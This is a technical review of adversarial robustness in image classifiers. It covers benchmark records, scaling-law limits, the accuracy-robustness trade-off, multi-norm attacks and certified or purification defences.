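A proven lower bound on robustness holds only if its assumptions do. In *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026) prove such a bound for a classifier that takes as input an image transformed by a network. If the network stretches distances near the image by at most a factor L, and the classifier tolerates a change of ε in the transformed space, the whole model tolerates a change of ε/L in the pixels. With ε = 1 and L = 5, every pixel change shorter than 0.2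 is safe. But their training limits L only at randomly sampled points, and random noise seldom points in the worst direction. They therefore describe the robustness they measured, such as 52.9% on MNIST under PGD at ε = 0.20, as empirical and not certified. Their tests use FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, which all depend on gradients, so it would be useful to add a gradient-free attack.

### Limits of standard tests

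Some critics think the standard test is too severe. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that simple detectors recognise AutoAttack's CIFAR-10 images at 8/255 almost perfectly, and concludes that such attacks would rarely succeed in practice. This result applies to an attacker who ignores the detector. An attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool it and the classifier together, and Carlini and colleagues consider a defence worth little until it has been tested against such an attacker.

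AutoAttack is also a fixed test, so researchers who keep the defences that score well under it may end up selecting those whose weaknesses it misses. This is one reason RobustBench invites outside attacks. Automated attack design could reduce this risk. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) builds a set of attacks automatically from AutoAttack's components. An earlier method, CAA (2021), also combines attacks automatically, but the user has to choose the length of the sequence and how to weigh success against computation. Both methods search among existing attacks, so breaking some defences may still require a person to come up with a new technique, as breaking thermometer encoding required BPDA.

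The tests also cover only small changes to natural images. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models confidently disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Their search used no gradients, so gradient masking could not affect it. The four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices about half the time. A rate near half is expected, because each choice that matched one model in a pair contradicted the other.

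The 17 models from the ImageNet comparison give better evidence, since they weren't used to make the pictures. They agreed with people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy were no closer to human judgement. Reznik and colleagues don't regard this as a failure of robustness, because the pictures fall outside the perturbation budgets used to train the models.

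## How much robustness the training buys

An ordinarily trained network has 0.00% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, measured with AutoAttack at an L-infinity budget of 8/255. With adversarial training, Mądry and colleagues' network reaches 44.04% and the current leader reaches 73.71%. The leader still misclassifies 20 more of every 100 images under attack than it does on clean images.

### The current records

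*Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) holds the L-infinity record on CIFAR-10. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) holds the L2 record, and *MIMIR* (2023) leads on ImageNet. These rankings come from the RobustBench table that Croce and colleagues maintain, as of May 2026.

| Test | Leader | Network | Parameters | Clean | AutoAttack |
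|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | Better Diffusion Models, 2023 | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | MIMIR, 2023 | Swin-L | 197 million | 78.62% | 59.68% |

In a name such as WideResNet-94-16, the first number is the depth in layers and the second is the width multiplier. The parameter count in that row is an estimate from shallower networks of the same width. Swin-L is a vision transformer, a network that cuts the image into patches and compares them with one another.

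Both CIFAR-10 leaders train on ten-step PGD examples with the TRADES loss, using millions of computer-generated images alongside the real ones. Before adversarial training, MIMIR pretrains the network to fill in hidden parts of images.

Other high entries modify a network after adversarial training. MeanSparse (2024) removes small variations in the network's internal signals, which is meant to increase robustness. The MeanSparse version scores 0.3 to 2.1 points lower in all six cases where the table also lists an unmodified network of the same design. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports 75.28% for the best MeanSparse version on CIFAR-10, which would be a record, but the RobustBench table lists it at 73.10%. RobustBench looks for the lowest accuracy under any reliable attack, so a stronger attack may explain the difference.

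The ImageNet record in the table is probably out of date. Training very large transformers on about a billion web images had already raised the L-infinity record by 11.4 points in 2024. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) then reported 71.54% under AutoAttack, which is 12 points above MIMIR if the paper used the standard budget of 4/255.

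### More data and larger networks

The best CIFAR-10 score had reached 65.87% by late 2020, according to RobustBench's *A standardized benchmark for adversarial robustness*. Gowal and colleagues trained that network, and they trained the same design with and without extra images. Their 2021 paper used 100 million images from a diffusion model, which turns random noise into pictures step by step. Comparing pairs of entries shows roughly how much each change contributed.

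| Change | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Extra real images, same network (Gowal, 2020) | 85.29% → 91.10% | 57.14% → 65.87% |
| ResNet-18 to WideResNet-70-16, same generated data (Gowal, 2021) | 87.35% → 88.74% | 58.50% → 66.10% |
| Newer diffusion model, same network (Gowal, 2021, to Better Diffusion Models, 2023) | 88.74% → 93.25% | 66.10% → 70.69% |
| Larger network and more images (2023 to Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024) | 93.25% → 93.68% | 70.69% → 73.71% |

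The last two rows also include other changes to the training, so they don't measure image quality or scale alone.

Extra images help because they reduce robust overfitting. The first large gain from extra data came in 2019, when Carmon and colleagues reached 59.53% robust accuracy by adding unlabelled photographs and labelling them with an ordinary classifier. Generated images remove the need to collect photographs, but they helped slightly less in Rebuffi and colleagues' 2021 work, where the same network reached 64.20% with generated images and 66.56% with real ones.

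Hendrycks and colleagues also made an early gain in 2019 by starting from a network pretrained on a larger dataset. Their network reached 54.92%, almost 11 points above Mądry and colleagues' result.

### What further scaling would cost

Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this approach could go. They trained WideResNets with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million generated images, and fitted the loss under attack to

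L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other symbols are fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. Both B and E also depended on image quality, which they measured with the Fréchet inception distance (FID). FID compares the statistics of generated and real images, and is zero when they match.

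With good generated images, the best use of ten times the computation is to make both the network and the dataset about three times larger. By this rule, the record-holding network of 2023 was too large for its training set. A network with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same total computation, scored 71.59%, while the older network, with 267 million parameters, scored 70.69%.

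The fitted curves level off near 90% robust accuracy, even with perfect generated images. Reaching that level would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading graphics processors of the time. Their own best model took a little over 10²¹ operations. The estimate is shaky because it extends the trend by a factor of nearly a billion in compute, and it covers only WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Two versions of the formula put the lowest reachable loss at 0.48 and 0.52, so the plateau doesn't depend on one exact form. But both assume that progress follows a power law, and a better training method could follow a different curve.

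To see whether people would do better, three members of the team labelled the 2,629 attacked test images that their best model had misclassified. They got about 64% of these right on average. If they also got right all 7,371 images that the model had classified correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau.

The agreement is less striking than it looks. The attack targeted the network, so the result doesn't measure how people would do against an attack designed to fool them. People were also about 25% more accurate on the clean versions of the same images but still made mistakes, so three or four of their 9.5 points of error would have occurred without any attack.

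The study shows that a budget of 8/255 can change what an image depicts. The team classed 727 of the 2,629 images as invalid because people, with GPT-4 as a fourth judge, could no longer reliably recognise the original class. In 39% of those, the model and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Excluding the invalid images raises the model's score to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. To get a perfect score on the standard test, a model would therefore have to give some images labels that most people would reject.

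### The loss of clean accuracy

Papers on robust models usually report clean accuracy but rarely include an ordinary model's score for comparison. Bunzel calculated the difference in clean accuracy for 186 models from RobustBench. The last column below uses only robust models for which there is a result from an ordinary model with exactly the same architecture.

| Test | Models | Mean clean accuracy | Mean robust accuracy | Clean accuracy lost, in points |
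|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity 8/255 | 98 | 87.5% | 53.4% | 7.9 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 91.8% | 76.4% | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, L-infinity 8/255 | 38 | 66.6% | 32.1% | 14.0 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity 4/255 | 30 | 73.1% | 46.7% | 8.5 |

The loss is largest on CIFAR-100, which has more classes, often similar ones. Comparing models with the same architecture probably understates the loss, because many of the robust models were trained on more images than the ordinary ones.

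Bunzel's larger headline gaps, up to 29.5 points on average, overstate the effect of adversarial training because they compare each robust model with the best ordinary classifier of any kind. On ImageNet, that classifier is CoCa, which learned from billions of outside images. Bunzel uses CoCa's 91.0% accuracy even in the comparison meant to exclude extra data.

Training the same architecture both ways gives a cleaner comparison. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) did this on ImageNet with three sizes of XCiT, another vision transformer. Ordinary training gave clean accuracies of 80.36%, 81.71% and 82.65%. The adversarially trained versions on RobustBench have clean accuracies of 72.34%, 74.04% and 73.76%, a loss of about eight or nine points. The paper describes the loss as roughly 10%, which is correct as a proportion of the original accuracy.

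### Whether the loss is unavoidable

Tsipras and colleagues argued in 2018 that robustness and accuracy can conflict even with unlimited data. Their example has one strong feature, which matches the correct label 95% of the time, and many weak ones, each only slightly related to the label. If there are 10,000 weak features, each with a mean of +0.03 for one class and −0.03 for the other and a standard deviation of 1, the sign of their average gives the right class 99.9% of the time.

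An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from +0.03 to −0.03. An attacked example of the first class whose strong feature is still correct then looks exactly like an unaltered example of the second class whose strong feature is misleading. Such misleading examples make up 5% of the clean data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most a fifth of them wrong, so it assigns at least 80% of these attacked examples to the wrong class, and its robust accuracy can't exceed 19%. A classifier that uses only the strong feature gets 95% on both clean and attacked examples, so it is far more robust but has four points less clean accuracy.

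The argument holds for data like this, but it may not hold for photographs. Yang and colleagues replied in 2020 that, in the standard image sets, images of different classes lie much further apart than the budget. On CIFAR-10, the closest two images of different classes differ by about 0.21 in at least one pixel value, while two perturbations of 8/255 can close a gap of only 0.063. The permitted regions around differently labelled images therefore don't overlap, so some classifier could be correct throughout all of them.

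This reply shows that such a classifier exists, but not that training can find it from 50,000 images. It also assumes that every permitted version of an image keeps its original label, and the invalid images in Bartoldson and colleagues' study cast doubt on that. Still, the records support the view that much of the loss comes from limited data. Gowal and colleagues' extra images raised both clean and robust accuracy, and the current leader beats Mądry and colleagues' network on both measures.

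Another way to reduce the loss of clean accuracy is to combine an adversarially trained network with an ordinary one. MixedNUTS (2024) does this without further training, by adjusting the robust network's logits so that its output gets more weight when it is confident. On CIFAR-100, Croce and colleagues list it at 83.08% clean and 41.80% robust accuracy, against 75.22% and 42.66% for the leading single network. The combination therefore gains almost eight points of clean accuracy and loses less than one point of robustness, though each prediction requires two networks. On CIFAR-10 the gain is much smaller relative to the loss, at about two points of clean accuracy for each point of robustness.

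*Generalist++* (2025) trains separate copies of a network for different goals and periodically combines their parameters into one. On ImageNet, it raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.92 points. It also used twice the usual number of epochs, so the method may account for only part of these small gains.

### Beyond the trained budget and norm

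Robustness drops quickly when an attack exceeds the perturbation budget used in training. In Ding and colleagues' tests, doubling the budget removed almost three-quarters of a PGD-trained model's robust accuracy. An attack that uses a different norm can reduce robust accuracy just as much.

The two-pixel classifier shows why. For a linear model, the smallest change that causes an error is the margin divided by a measure of the weights that depends on the attack's norm. The divisor is the sum of the absolute weights for an L-infinity attack, the Euclidean length of the weight vector for an L2 attack, and the largest absolute weight for an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute pixel changes. The table compares the original classifier with one whose margin is 4x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 1.8. Both have a margin of 0.4 on the image (0.6, 0.4).

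| Smallest change that causes an error | Original classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity | 0.080 | 0.089 |
| L2 | 0.111 | 0.099 |
| L1 | 0.133 | 0.100 |

Training against L-infinity attacks favours the second classifier on this image, although it is easier to fool under both other norms.

Mądry and colleagues originally reported that their MNIST network, trained only against L-infinity attacks, also resisted large L2 changes. Their PGD tests overstated this resistance because the thresholds in the network's first layer often leave an L2 attack with no useful gradient. In 2018, Schott and colleagues used attacks that don't need gradients and found the network still highly vulnerable to L2 changes. It was also more vulnerable than an undefended network to changes in a small number of pixels. An L2 attack can concentrate all of its permitted change on a few pixels and push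 each one well past the threshold. For example, a total L2 change of 1 can shift four pixels by 0.5 each, though it is much smaller than an L-infinity change of 0.3 to all 784 pixels, which has an L2 length of 8.4.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019) tried to remedy this by training on several norms at once, using either all the attacks together or whichever produced the highest loss. Neither method produced a model as robust to each norm as one trained for that norm alone. On MNIST, accuracy against the combined attacks was only about 50%, again partly because of masked gradients. They also proved that, for a simple kind of data, increasing robustness to one norm must reduce robustness to another.

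Maini, Wong and Kolter improved on this in *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* by combining the norms inside PGD. At every step, their attack computes one update for each norm and keeps the one that raises the loss most. They reported 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 against L-infinity, L2 and L1 attacks with budgets of 0.03, 0.5 and 12, counting an image only if the model classified it correctly under all three. On ImageNet, *Generalist++* raised this kind of combined accuracy by 0.95 points for a wide ResNet-50.

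Pixel norms describe fog, rotation and colour changes poorly. Croce and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 models on 1,000 images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary network scored 74.4%, while three networks trained for L-infinity robustness scored 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0%. Fog lowers contrast smoothly across the whole image, unlike the fine patterns these networks trained on.

Whether adversarial training helps with corruptions such as noise and blur depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network averages 73.46% accuracy across many kinds of corruption, and Rebuffi and colleagues' L-infinity model reaches 82.82%. On ImageNet, an adversarially trained wide ResNet-50 scores 36.09%, below the 39.48% of an ordinary ResNet-50. The type of corruption also matters. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* found in 2025 that adversarial fine-tuning helped ResNet-50 models with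 structural changes to images but not with changes in colour. For someone worried mainly about weather or poor cameras, training on those conditions directly is a better choice.

### Robust models and human categories

Evidence is mixed on whether models that resist small perturbations have learned to see categories as people do. When Golan and colleagues made images on which a robust and an ordinary classifier disagreed, people tended to agree with the robust one. Reznik and colleagues made images on which two robust models disagreed. When a model was one of those two, it predicted an individual's choice about half the time, while the majority view of other people did so 85% to 87% of the time. On images built from disagreements between two other models, all four main models beat chance but still did worse than the majority view.

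Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, link the mismatch to the reason adversarial examples persist. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class with more than 90% confidence, and estimate how many independent directions that set occupies. To sample it, they start from random noise and adjust the pixels until the network is confident enough. They then measure the spread of the samples with the participation ratio:

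d = (Σλⱼ)² / Σλⱼ²

Each λⱼ is the variance of the samples along one of their principal directions. If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, d is 10.

Real CIFAR-10 images of one class have a dimension d of about 10, while an ordinary network's version of the same class has a dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. The network's class therefore extends in nearly every direction in the space of images, and Salvatore and colleagues argue that any picture must lie close to it. Among 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy had lower-dimensional classes, but even the most robust network's classes had a much higher dimension than real images do.

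A simplified model in which a class is a random ellipsoid supports the argument. Each direction the ellipsoid lacks adds about 1/6 to its squared distance from a random image, so the squared distance falls from about 500 for a thin ellipsoid to about 50 for a full one. That is still an L2 distance of about 7, whereas the Carlini-Wagner attack needed less than 1 on ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The model shows why dimension could matter but doesn't come close to explaining how fragile real networks are.

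The sampling method also weakens the evidence. A fragile network becomes confident after a tiny change to the starting noise, so the samples remain almost pure noise and spread in nearly every direction. A robust network needs larger, more organised changes. The measured dimension may therefore be partly a result of fragility rather than a separate cause of it.

### Other defences

Adversarial training can't rule out errors that its attacks miss. Certified training and randomised smoothing can, though only within a stated budget.

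| Defence | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | None | Attack steps in every update |
| Certified training | No permitted change fools the model on a certified image | Much lower clean accuracy at large budgets |
| Randomised smoothing | No change within a calculated L2 distance alters the prediction, with high probability | Many passes per prediction |
| Purification | None | Repeated denoising at test time |

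Certified training calculates limits on how far every signal in the network can move when the input varies within the budget. It then trains the model so that the correct class scores highest even under the worst combination of signals within those limits. The limits are cautious and grow looser from layer to layer. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, strong methods from 2022 and 2023 could certify only about 35% of test images, with clean accuracy a little over 50%. The certified figure is less than half of the leading AutoAttack score, but no future attack within the budget can lower it.

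If the noise in randomised smoothing has standard deviation σ and the most common prediction has probability p, that prediction can't change within an L2 distance of

r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, r is 0.32. Certifying a distance of 0.5 requires p to be at least 0.977. The method suits L2 budgets much better than L-infinity ones, because covering every change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image would take an L2 distance of 1.74. Estimating p with enough confidence can take many thousands of passes per image, and more noise extends the guarantee but makes the pictures harder to classify.

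Purification uses a generative model to clean an image before an ordinary classifier classifies it. The best-known version, DiffPure, adds noise to the image and then removes it with a diffusion model. DiffPure can protect an existing classifier without retraining, but it must run the denoising steps for every prediction. Habibi and colleagues cite 71.29% accuracy for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 under the version of AutoAttack for randomised models. This figure is not directly comparable with the RobustBench scores.

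Their own network uses neither adversarial training nor purification. Its internal units behave like coupled oscillators, which pull one another back into step after a disturbance, and it is first trained to predict one altered view of an image from another. They report 76.63% accuracy under the same randomised test. This is higher than any L-infinity score for CIFAR-10 on RobustBench, but the tests differ, so it doesn't show that the network is more robust than the leading adversarially trained ones. It is also less accurate than those networks on clean images.
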